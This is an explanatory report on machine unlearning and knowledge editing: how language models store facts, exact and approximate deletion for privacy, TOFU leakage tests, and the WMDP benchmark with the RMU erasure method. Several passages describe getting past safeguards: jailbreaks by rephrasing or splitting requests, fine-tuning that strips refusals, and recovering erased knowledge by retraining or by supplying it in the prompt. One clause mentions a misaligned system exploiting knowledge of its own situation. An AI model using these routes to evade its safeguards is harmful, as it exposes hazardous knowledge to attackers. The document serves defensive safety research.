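# Adding and erasing specific knowledge in large AI models as a means of control

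## What it means to add and erase knowledge in a trained model

Machine unlearning and knowledge editing change what a trained AI model knows without retraining it from scratch. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge, while editing changes what the model states about a chosen fact. Researchers began working on unlearning because privacy law lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, and some now want to use it for safety. If a developer could remove a model's knowledge of how to attack computer systems, it would have less reason to worry about people misusing the model. How realistic this is depends largely on how a model stores its knowledge.

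### Where a fact sits in a model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word (a "token"). It is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength, and large models have billions of weights. Any knowledge the model has on its own is stored in these weights rather than in a separate list of facts.

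Training sets a model's weights in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the network. When the network predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the same error less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so developers do not want to repeat it just to remove one fact. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the same weights in the same way, but with a much smaller and more deliberately chosen collection, such as radiological images or sample answers that decline dangerous requests.

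A database keeps each customer's record in its own row, so an administrator can delete that row and then show that it is gone and that the others are unchanged. A model has no separate record for each fact. It learns that Paris is the capital of France from thousands of sentences in several languages, in texts as different as travel guides and football reports. Training on each sentence changes a great many weights by a tiny amount, and training on texts about other subjects changes the same weights.

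Still, some parts of the network matter more than others for storing a given fact. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), which re-examines a method for editing facts, describes the storage as "distributed but partially localizable". Researchers can look for the layer that matters most for a fact and overwrite the association there. But the weights they overwrite also hold other facts, and two earlier editing methods that the study reviews have nothing in their formulas to protect those facts.

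A model can also recall a single fact by more than one route. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on invented facts, such as which actors starred together in a nonexistent film. To find the weights responsible for recall, they ran each original model but swapped in weights from its fine-tuned version at chosen points in the sentence. They found two points that mattered. While processing the first actor's name, the model can attach the new information to the name and carry it forward. It can also retrieve the information at the last token before the answer, even if it attached nothing to the name earlier.

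The patched models scored close to the fully fine-tuned ones when they had the new weights at both points, but near zero when they had the new weights everywhere else. In some cases either route alone was enough. The models had just learned these facts through fine-tuning, and facts repeated thousands of times in pretraining may be stored differently. The finding still complicates erasure, because an intervention that blocks one route can leave the other open.

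### Two operations on the same weights

Adding and erasing knowledge both start from the trained weights and return a changed copy, and the arithmetic is similar. If M(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to an answer y after a prompt x, ordinary training on a text lowers −log M(y | x), which is large when that probability is small. Gradient ascent, the crudest kind of unlearning, raises the same quantity on the texts to be forgotten.

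Task vectors, which Ilharco and colleagues proposed in 2023, are more literal still. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material, notes how far each weight moved, and subtracts that movement from the original:

new weights = W − (W′ − W)

Here W stands for the original weights and W′ for the weights after extra training. Adding the difference between them would teach the model the material, so subtracting it should erase that knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) surveys these methods and reports problems with the simple ones: reversed training tends to disrupt unrelated knowledge, and task vectors are sensitive to their settings.

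Erasure is harder to verify than addition. To check an addition, one can at least ask the model and look for the new answer. Failing to get an answer after an erasure proves little, because the model may hold the knowledge without expressing it. It therefore helps to distinguish removal, which means that nobody can recover the information from the weights, from suppression, which means that the model has stopped expressing something its weights still hold.

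Most researchers use "unlearning" for both outcomes, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object to this in *Position*. They would reserve the word for deleting a precisely specified set of training examples, judged against a model retrained without those examples, and would call most of the rest suppression, editing or obfuscation. The broad usage has stuck, though, so readers of this literature have to check each time which outcome a method achieved.

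### What an intervention has to achieve

To give people reliable control, a change to what a model knows should cover every form of the targeted knowledge, have few side effects, last through further training, and be verifiable. Barez and colleagues judge unlearning methods by similar criteria, plus the amount of computation required and resistance to attacks that try to reconstruct the training data.

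The reach of a change is hard to define. A developer specifies the target through examples, called the forget set, but these rarely cover all of it, so someone has to decide what else the model should forget. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates two aims. One is to remove the influence of particular records, as when a person wants hers deleted. The other is to remove a whole concept, including instances nobody has listed, as when a developer wants to get rid of a dangerous behaviour. The paper gives the example of a dataset of shapes with many circles and few stars, and a forget set of two circles and one star. A model trained without those three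 items still gets the two circles right, because it learned about circles from the others, but it fails on the star.

Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and S_full every example in D that shows the unwanted behaviour. The developer supplies only S, but ideally wants a model that is indistinguishable from one trained on D without S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice nobody may be able to say which examples are in S_full.

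Side effects are changes to knowledge or abilities that the intervention should have left alone. Researchers look for them with a retain set, which contains examples on which the model's performance should stay the same. Avoiding side effects conflicts with reach, because the more broadly a developer erases knowledge of dangerous virology, the more ordinary biology the model is likely to lose.

A change to a model's knowledge should last through later training, because developers keep fine-tuning models after release. The risk of reversal is greater for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, because a stranger can deliberately fine-tune them to bring erased knowledge back.

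Yoon and colleagues find that verification is the weakest part of current practice. Many tests count a model as having forgotten something if it fails to reproduce a reference answer. A model that refuses every question therefore gets an excellent score, even though a model that had never seen the material might give partly correct answers by working them out from other things it knows.

All this applies to additions too. The model should still give the corrected fact when the question is reworded, and the correction should leave neighbouring facts unchanged and persist through further training. It should also be possible to tell whether the model uses the new fact in its reasoning or only repeats it.

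### Why refusals and filters may not be enough

Developers already have ways to keep dangerous knowledge from reaching users. In refusal training, they fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with harmless replies, or reward the harmless one of two replies. Separate filters screen the model's inputs and outputs. These measures act on behaviour. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that they leave the knowledge stored in the model unchanged, and that a determined attacker may still get past them to reach it.

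Attackers do get past safeguards by rephrasing a request or breaking it into pieces that each look innocent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The success rate of attacks had been falling but was still relatively high at the end of 2025. Someone who has the model's weights hardly needs such tricks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, notes that fine-tuning easily strips the safeguards from a stolen or openly released model. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also leave out the filters.

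The general argument for erasure is that a safeguard over existing knowledge has to work every time, because each failure exposes that knowledge. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it, however clever the prompt. This argument is strong, but it applies only to methods that remove knowledge. A method that only suppresses knowledge is another safeguard that can fail, so the case for using it depends on how its cost and reliability compare with those of refusals and filters.

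If developers could add knowledge as well as erase it, they could match what a model knows to who is using it. Much of the worrying material is dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Virology, for example, helps people make vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen more deadly. Anthropic gives the case of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs a model able to discuss advanced virology, while the public version should lack that ability. Training two frontier models from scratch would cost too much, so there is interest in removable modules, which are sets of weights reserved for one field. A developer could keep the virology module for the laboratory and delete it for everyone else.

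Other methods control access to a model's knowledge without erasing it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting a model's outputs into categories and letting users unlock a category by proving their identity or showing a certificate, such as one in biosafety. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains the model to give hazardous answers only when the operator's software inserts a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. Legitimate users can then still use the knowledge, but it stays in the weights, and the paper acknowledges the risk if someone circumvents the marker.

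The other benefit of having both operations is that developers can repair a model. A model trained before the election of Pope Leo XIV gives an outdated answer when asked who is pope, and people discover other errors only when they use the model. Developers now handle such errors by fine-tuning the model further and connecting it to databases of recent facts. A precise edit would correct the error in the weights themselves and ideally change nothing else.

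### Where Barez and colleagues expect unlearning to work

Barez and colleagues set out the possible safety uses twice, dividing them a little differently each time. Taken together they come to five:

- managing safety-critical knowledge, such as routes for making chemical weapons or the details of software vulnerabilities;
- blunting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and undoing the effects of poisoned training data;
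- correcting a model's values and making it easier for people to correct, which includes taking away knowledge of its own situation that a misaligned system could exploit;
- supporting governance, through audits and tests that check whether a model complies with the rules;
- privacy and legal compliance.

They call privacy the "most viable application" because the developer in those cases has to remove specific, identifiable data. They judge control of capabilities to be the hardest, with difficulty increasing gradually in between. The influence of particular training examples is relatively easy to remove. General knowledge that came from many texts is harder to remove, knowledge that is dangerous only when certain people use it is harder still, and abilities that did not come from any particular text are the hardest.

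This ranking rests on a distinction between knowledge and capability. Knowledge, in their sense, is usually localized, like a single fact. A capability is the ability to do something, and it arises when many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, work together.

Planning a holiday is a harmless example of a capability. A model that draws up an itinerary uses what it has learned about geography, transport and food. One piece of that knowledge might be that a night train runs between two particular cities. If a developer erases it, the model can still plan the trip by bus. To remove trip planning itself, the developer would have to remove geography, the reading of timetables, or the skill of putting steps in order, each of which has many other uses. If these remain, the model can still plan trips even if the developer has deleted every travel guide it was trained on. Barez and colleagues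 fear the same is true of chemistry and programming.

### The main objections

Most of the objections to unlearning as a safety tool come from the same paper.

- Light fine-tuning, even on harmless and unrelated text, can bring erased knowledge back.
- A model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge that nobody thought to erase.
- Erasing dual-use knowledge takes it away from doctors and security engineers as well as from attackers.
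- A model that knows nothing of a danger may fail to recognise it, and so may write the very security flaw it should have avoided.
- No existing test reliably shows that knowledge has gone and is not just out of sight.
- Repeated erasures, or erasure on top of other safety measures, can wear down the model's general performance.
- Some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, a problem that Anthropic considers open for filtered training data and removable modules too.

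## Deleting personal data on request: the original use of unlearning

Suppose a woman has shopped at the same online store for ten years. The store has trained a model on her orders and those of a million other customers to predict what people will buy next. She now wants the store to delete everything it holds about her. In the European Union, she can rely on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law in application since 2018. The article, headed *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, obliges an organisation to erase a person's data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists these grounds in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. One is that the person has withdrawn her consent and the organisation has no other lawful basis for using the data.

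Deleting a customer's orders from a database doesn't remove their influence on the weights of a model trained on them, and someone may be able to infer the orders from the model. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) describes such an attack on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site. The attackers inferred six purchases per user with 90% accuracy, for over a million users, by watching how the site's recommendations changed.

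It is still legally unsettled whether Article 17 covers the model, though machine-learning researchers often assume it does, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers. Deleting the whole model because one customer asked would probably go too far, since the model was also trained on everyone else's data. Researchers have therefore looked for a way to remove one person's contribution and keep the rest.

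### Retraining as the exact standard

The obvious way is to delete her orders and retrain the model from the beginning, so that nothing in the new weights can come from her data. Cao and Yang, who named machine unlearning, call this the naive approach because it is slow. Retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, without one bad sample took more than a day.

They found a shortcut for models that use only a few sums computed from their training data. For instance, a store that ranked products by average rating could keep the total of the ratings and the number of them. To delete a customer's rating, it could subtract that rating from the total and one from the count, then divide again. The same idea cut the time needed to remove data from Zozzle from a day to less than a second.

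Each step of training a neural network starts from weights that earlier steps have changed, so the network can't be reduced to a few sums, and a customer's orders affect every later adjustment. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that nobody had an efficient way to measure how much one record had contributed to the final weights. Training also shuffles the examples at random, so two runs on the same data can end with different weights. The store therefore has no single correct set of weights to aim for after a deletion.

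Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning as successful if training with a person's data and then unlearning it gives the same distribution of possible models as training without it. Researchers call this exact unlearning. Differential privacy, a popular technique that limits how much any one record can affect a model, does not meet this definition. Its limit must be above zero for the model to learn anything, but deletion requires that the person's contribution be zero.

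### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues propose a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which reduces the work of exact deletion by preparing for it before training. The store divides its customers into, say, 20 equal groups, or shards, and trains a separate model on each. To make a prediction, it runs all 20 models and takes a majority vote. Only one model was trained on the woman's orders, so when she asks for deletion, the store retrains that model on the rest of its shard, which takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining everything.

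Dividing each shard into slices saves more time. The store trains on the shard's data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice. If her orders are in slice 40 of 50, it returns to the copy saved before slice 40 and continues training without them. Keeping all those copies takes extra storage. According to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), slicing works only for models that learn incrementally, as neural networks do, while sharding without slicing works for any kind of model.

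The saving shrinks as requests increase. If ten random customers ask for deletion and the store handles the requests together, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is (19/20)^10, or about 60%, so the store has to retrain about eight of its 20 models on average. With 60 requests, it has to retrain about 19. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' observation that sharding saves time only when there are fewer than three requests per shard.

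They tried 20 shards of 50 slices each on several collections of data:

| Training data | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet (photographs of many kinds of object) | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 percentage points |

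Speed falls partly because more requests touch more shards, with 8 random requests touching about seven and 39 touching about seventeen. Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which was enough for the simpler tasks but far too little for ImageNet. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the loss of accuracy to about 2 points. However, if someone asked for deletion from that other data, the developer would face the original problem again.

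The method is hardly practical for large language models. Cooper and colleagues note that a developer has to build it in from the start, so it cannot help with an existing model such as Llama 3 405B, and that it is very expensive at that scale. Retraining may also take longer than the law allows. California's privacy act gives a business 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90, and pretraining a large model can take months.

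### A guarantee for approximate deletion

A store that did not train in shards can instead adjust the existing weights and try to prove that the result is close to a retrained model. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) names Guo and colleagues (2020) among the first to offer such a proof. Their version, which *Hard to Forget* (2021) sets out, was for linear models, which are far simpler than neural networks. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) applies the same condition to training algorithms in general. For every set S of possible models, both of these must hold:

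P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ

P(retrained model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned model in S) + δ

The small numbers ε and δ set how much the two probabilities may differ. If ε and δ are both zero, the probabilities must be equal and the unlearning is exact.

The set S can stand for any property that someone might test a model for, such as predicting that the woman will buy baby clothes. Suppose a model retrained without her data would make this prediction in 20% of training runs, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. By the first line, the probability that the unlearned model makes it is at most 23%, and by the second, at least 17%. Because both lines hold for every possible test, no test of the model can give more than slight evidence of whether the store ever trained on her orders.

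A model that malfunctioned whenever her name came up would violate the first line, because a retrained model would almost never do that. The second line rules out a less obvious clue, which is that the model never gives an answer that retrained models occasionally give.

*The Unseen Threat* points out that existing proofs of the guarantee assume training has a unique solution, or at least a unique distribution of solutions, which may not be true of complex models. No one can confirm the condition by examining one finished model, because it concerns the probabilities of many possible models. The guarantee also covers only the influence of the woman's own records. If other customers' orders are enough to predict what she will buy, a model retrained without her records will still predict it, and the guarantee allows the unlearned model to do the same.

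### Testing deletion in a language model

The model could also be a chatbot whose training text included posts about the woman's life. Almost all the methods with proofs were made for models that sort things into categories, so researchers usually test deletion in language models by asking the models questions. They often ask about invented people, because then they know exactly where the model learned the facts.

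*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, describes one such test. Microsoft Research publicised it in November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. They then used six methods to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

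The main score, forget quality, measures how closely the model's behaviour on the forgotten authors resembles that of a model that never trained on them. Two of the methods work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. They scored low with two authors to forget and almost zero with 20. The other four train the model further. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO train it away from the old answers, while RMU, developed for hazardous knowledge, disrupts the model's internal processing of the material. Gupta and colleagues tested only these four with harder questions, and only in the version with two forgotten authors.

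They asked 40 questions about the two authors in eight different styles. A second language model reworded the attempts that failed, and a third scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality | Leakage under varied questioning |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
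| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | not given | 87.5% |

On these numbers, a method with a nearly perfect forget-quality score lowered leakage by only about 13 percentage points. Leakage depended heavily on how someone asked. When Gupta and colleagues just translated the questions into seven other languages, only 2.95% of replies leaked, though they measured leakage differently in that test.

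The leakage figures probably overstate what the model remembered. When a person checked ten replies by hand, the automatic scorer was right about seven. In one case it counted a leak although the model had made up both parents' occupations. More importantly, the study gives no leakage rate for a model that never trained on the two authors. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that even such a model answers a considerable share of TOFU questions correctly. Some answers are easy to guess, such as the one Gupta and colleagues use to illustrate a leak, that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City.

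Other leaks are hard to explain as guesses. One model repeated word for word a long sentence about how the professions of an author's parents had shaped his style. So some of the knowledge certainly survived, but because the comparison is missing, we cannot tell how much of the 72.8% came from memory.

*Leak@k* (2025) measured what happens when someone samples many replies to a question from an unlearned model. On TOFU and a benchmark built from news articles, the chance of a leak rose sharply with the number of samples. *Divergence Decoding* (2026), which uses auxiliary models to steer the output, reports that one version of its method leaked no more on the same repeated-sampling test than a model retrained without the data. A retrained model is the right comparison, and the result suggests that heavy leakage is a weakness of particular methods. But TOFU's facts are invented and few, and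 the result may not extend to a real person who is mentioned on thousands of web pages.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Even if the chatbot's developer retrained it without any of the posts about the woman, it might still reveal things about her. Cooper and colleagues argue that removing training data and suppressing outputs are different aims, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other.

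Removing someone's data from a model does not guarantee that the model will never output it, because models generalise. A model that has learned what phone numbers look like could produce a person's number without having seen it. If a user supplies a person's age and address, a model trained on data about similar people might correctly infer that the person has a certain illness. The paper gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons pictures, with no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse among them. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the training pictures included people's own shared photographs from places like Disney World.

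Suppression may even require the developer to keep the data, since a filter that blocks the woman's phone number has to contain the number. If a law requires removing a record from the training data, blocking the output would probably not be enough. But a court may require less than removal. In 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain results from people in the EU who searched for a person's name, but did not necessarily require it to delete the stored information.

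Whether the woman needs removal or suppression depends on her complaint. If she objects that the developer used her posts without consent, removal may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about her from other people's data. If she objects to what the chatbot tells strangers, she needs suppression. Removal also requires someone to find all her records. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a request to delete her photographs should cover family pictures that include other people, or ones where she is only in the background.

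Their argument is convincing about guarantees but less convincing as a reason to give up on removal, because they accept that removing data may make similar outputs less likely. Researchers can measure the size of that reduction, and it may still be worth having without a guarantee. They also forecast little technical improvement in the near future, but this does not follow from the distinction.

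### Whether success with personal data carries over to safety

A developer who receives a deletion request has a list of records to remove, though the list may be hard to complete, and wants a model equivalent to one that never saw them. Someone who wants to stop a model from helping to make chemical weapons usually has no such list. A model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from ordinary school chemistry, though Cooper and colleagues allow that a few items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are dangerous enough to single out. Success is also judged differently, by whether the model can help an attacker, whatever data it learned from.

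A model can meet one of these standards and fail the other. If a developer retrains a model without ten papers on a dangerous virus, the deletion is perfect by the privacy standard. But if the model can work out the same steps from textbooks, it is as dangerous as before. Another developer might damage a model so badly that it produces gibberish whenever anyone mentions a virus. That model is useless to an attacker who wants help with viruses, but it fails the privacy standard because no retrained model would behave that way.

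Attackers can also supply the erased information themselves. Cooper and colleagues describe a user who has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs the model only to explain the difficult parts. Even if the developer has erased the recipe, the user can paste it into the prompt, and the model can reason about it. This is less of a worry with personal data, because anyone who can paste in the woman's address already has it.

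Some safety problems do involve a known list of data to delete. Cao and Yang originally proposed unlearning for security as well as privacy, and one of their examples was a malware detector whose training data an attacker had polluted. Once the operator has found the false samples, removing them is the same task as removing a customer's orders, so the same method should work for both. A developer could likewise put a known set of dangerous papers into one shard and later delete that shard's model. The deletion would be exact, but someone would still have to test what a model can do without those papers to find out whether what remains is safe.

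A failure with personal data may be more informative than a success. The facts in TOFU are about as easy to remove as any a language model could learn, since the model learned them from a small set of questions and answers and nothing else in its training supports them. If a persistent questioner can still extract those facts after a method has been applied, the method is unlikely to remove virology, which a model learns from thousands of overlapping texts. However, a developer might accept losing much of the neighbouring biology for the sake of safety, so a method too blunt to remove two biographies cleanly might still work on a whole field. RMU leaked the most about the fictional authors, but its designers meant it for hazardous subjects.

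## Erasing hazardous knowledge after training: the WMDP benchmark and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) contains the best-known proposal to use unlearning against weapons and cyberattacks. The proposal is for companies that keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Such a company would erase the hazardous knowledge just before making the model available, so that a user who got past the refusals still could not get that knowledge from the model. If the company let customers fine-tune the model, it could repeat the erasure afterwards.

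Before the WMDP benchmark, nobody outside the large developers could tell whether hazardous knowledge had been erased from a model. The developers tested their models for dangerous abilities in private, and each test covered only a few scenarios. Li and colleagues therefore published WMDP, which anyone could run, and RMU, an erasure method that did well on it.

### A test made of proxy questions

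The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Specialists wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark* gives the number of questions as 4,157, the size of the first release.

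The WMDP questions are based on the steps an attacker would have to take. In a cyberattack, these are gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control without being noticed. Many of the cybersecurity questions are about the second step, which is often the hardest.

A public list of the most dangerous questions, with answers, would help attackers. The writers therefore asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. Similarly, an examiner could test for skill at forging paintings by asking about old pigments and how canvas ages, without publishing instructions for forgery. According to Li and colleagues, a low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it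 knows.

The project dropped questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against American export controls. The screening left 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish, which Li and colleagues used to test whether the public questions were a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored about the same on the unpublished questions as on the public ones, both before and after erasure.

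This is good evidence that the erasure extended to facts that aren't in the public questions. But the secret questions came from the same project and had the same format, so they can't measure how much a model would help someone over weeks of planning. Li and colleagues concede that multiple-choice questions may miss dangers that appear only in longer tasks.

Guessing also affects the scores. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

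accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on biology and 44.0% on cybersecurity. Corrected for guessing, these scores correspond to knowing about 52% and 25% of the answers. The model therefore had less cybersecurity knowledge to erase, so a fall to near 25% accuracy, the level of random guessing, is a smaller achievement there than in biology.

### Why gradient ascent damages a model

The simplest way to erase this knowledge would be gradient ascent, which raises −log M(y | x) on the forget set instead of lowering it.

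Ordinary training slows down by itself, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the corrections shrink as the model approaches it. Gradient ascent has no such limit, because the loss it increases can rise forever. The loss is 2.3 when the model gives the next word a probability of one in ten, 6.9 at one in a thousand, and 13.8 at one in a million. The weights therefore keep changing long after the model can no longer answer the question.

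A paper on a dangerous virus consists mostly of ordinary English. Gradient ascent on that paper makes the model less likely to predict words like "the" and "increased" as well as the virology, and it changes weights that the model also uses for other subjects.

*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) measured how badly gradient ascent can damage a model. Gradient ascent on the biology texts lowered a model's WMDP biology score from 63.6% to 24.0%, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, from 57.7% to 26.9%. Both scores fell to about the level of random guessing.

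Developers can limit the damage by also training the model to keep its original behaviour on harmless text, or by changing only the weights most closely related to the target. Li and colleagues tried SCRUB, a method of the first kind, which alternates between training the model to move away from its original predictions on the forget set and training it to match them on the retain set. Zephyr-7B still got 43.8% of the biology questions right, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.43. SCRUB was designed for classifying images, so the approach may be able to do better.

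### How RMU works

Li and colleagues devised a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a piece of text and passes to the next layer. The procedure has five steps.

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison, and choose a fairly early layer. In Zephyr-7B this was layer 7.
2. Draw a random direction u, which is a list of random numbers scaled to have length 1. Keep the same u throughout.
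3. Run hazardous text through the model being changed. For each token, measure how far the chosen layer's activations h_new are from the target c·u, and take the average:

   L_forget = mean ‖h_new − c·u‖²

4. Run harmless text through both models, and measure how far the new activations have moved from the original ones, h_old:

   L_retain = mean ‖h_new − h_old‖²

5. Adjust the weights to make L_forget + α·L_retain as small as possible, and repeat.

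An example with two activations instead of thousands shows how the terms trade off. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). If a token of hazardous text has activations (1, 2), its squared distance from the target is 5² + 6² = 61, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. Suppose the adjustment also moves the activations on a token of harmless text from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2). The squared distance between those two points is only 0.01, but with α at 1,200 it adds 12 to the total. Training therefore favours changes that move the activations on hazardous text a long way and barely affect those on harmless text.

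The number c sets how large the activations on hazardous text should become. Li and colleagues found that later layers have trouble processing very large activations, so the model can't turn them into a sensible answer. They set c to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. If c is too small, the method may fail, because the model's activations on hazardous text may already be larger than the target. Barez and colleagues describe a later version that adapts the size of the target to avoid this.

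The number α sets how much weight training gives to preserving the model's other knowledge. A higher α protects general knowledge better but makes the hazardous knowledge harder to disrupt. It was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral.

The direction u is random and has no meaning. An earlier version of RMU, called CUT, steered the activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that CUT worked because it changed the size of the activations, not their direction, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one.

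RMU avoids the main problem of gradient ascent because L_forget can't fall below zero, its value when the activations match the target. RMU also takes little compute, since it changes weights in only three layers. Because it changes so few layers, Li and colleagues wondered whether it obscures knowledge more than it removes it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that further training brought back about 28 percentage points of the accuracy Zephyr-7B had lost.

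The choice of texts matters as much as the formula. For biology, the forget set contained the research papers from which the specialists had written the questions, though not the questions themselves. For cybersecurity, it contained passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which a language model had rated as detailed guides to attacking systems. The harmless text came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless papers on general biology, but RMU worked better without them, because training on such similar material tended to restore the erased knowledge. As a result, the training included nothing to preserve the model's knowledge of ordinary virology.

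### What the models lost

These are the results from 2024, as percentages of correct answers before and after RMU:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
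| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Unlearning appears successful in the first three rows, where the models lost most of the knowledge that the hazardous questions test and their general-knowledge scores fell by at most two points. Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP chemistry stayed at 45.8% because Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge. They doubted that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

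The last two rows show that Zephyr-7B lost harmless introductory virology at least as thoroughly as the hazardous biology RMU was supposed to erase. Allowing for guessing, it went from knowing about 52% of the hazardous biology answers to 8%, and from 37% of the virology answers to 1%. The overall MMLU score barely reflects this because virology is only one of 57 subjects, and even losing all of that knowledge lowers the average by about half a point.

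The loss of accuracy in neighbouring subjects depends on what a developer erases. When Li and colleagues used RMU to erase economics from Zephyr-7B, accuracy in econometrics fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%. When they erased law, accuracy in jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Econometrics relies heavily on statistics, which the model can learn elsewhere, while jurisprudence has far more in common with the rest of law.

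In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) looked for losses of safe knowledge closer to the hazardous material. They had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity on the same topics as WMDP, such as how a pathogen works or how defenders detect an attack. The original Zephyr-7B answered 98% of the biology questions and 96% of the cybersecurity questions. The RMU version that Li and colleagues released answered 47% and 46%.

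The exact figures deserve some caution. No human expert checked the biology questions, and they may be easier than the "expert-level" description suggests, since the same small model scored only 72% on high-school and college biology in MMLU. Even if the questions are easy, though, the model used to answer them. A fall of about 50 points is also far too large to be sampling error from having only 100 questions per subject.

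### Newer methods on the same benchmark

Researchers still use WMDP to compare methods, and several report better results than RMU. NSRU, the method in the null-space paper, trains the model towards safe replies written in advance. In one run, it lowered the biology score to 27.3%, while MMLU fell from 57.7% to 56.5%. In a separate run, it lowered the cybersecurity score to 27.7%, while MMLU fell from 57.7% to 57.5%. Of the recent results covered here, these best combine low WMDP scores with a small loss on MMLU, although MMLU questions in related subjects may miss the kind of damage that Diamant and colleagues found.

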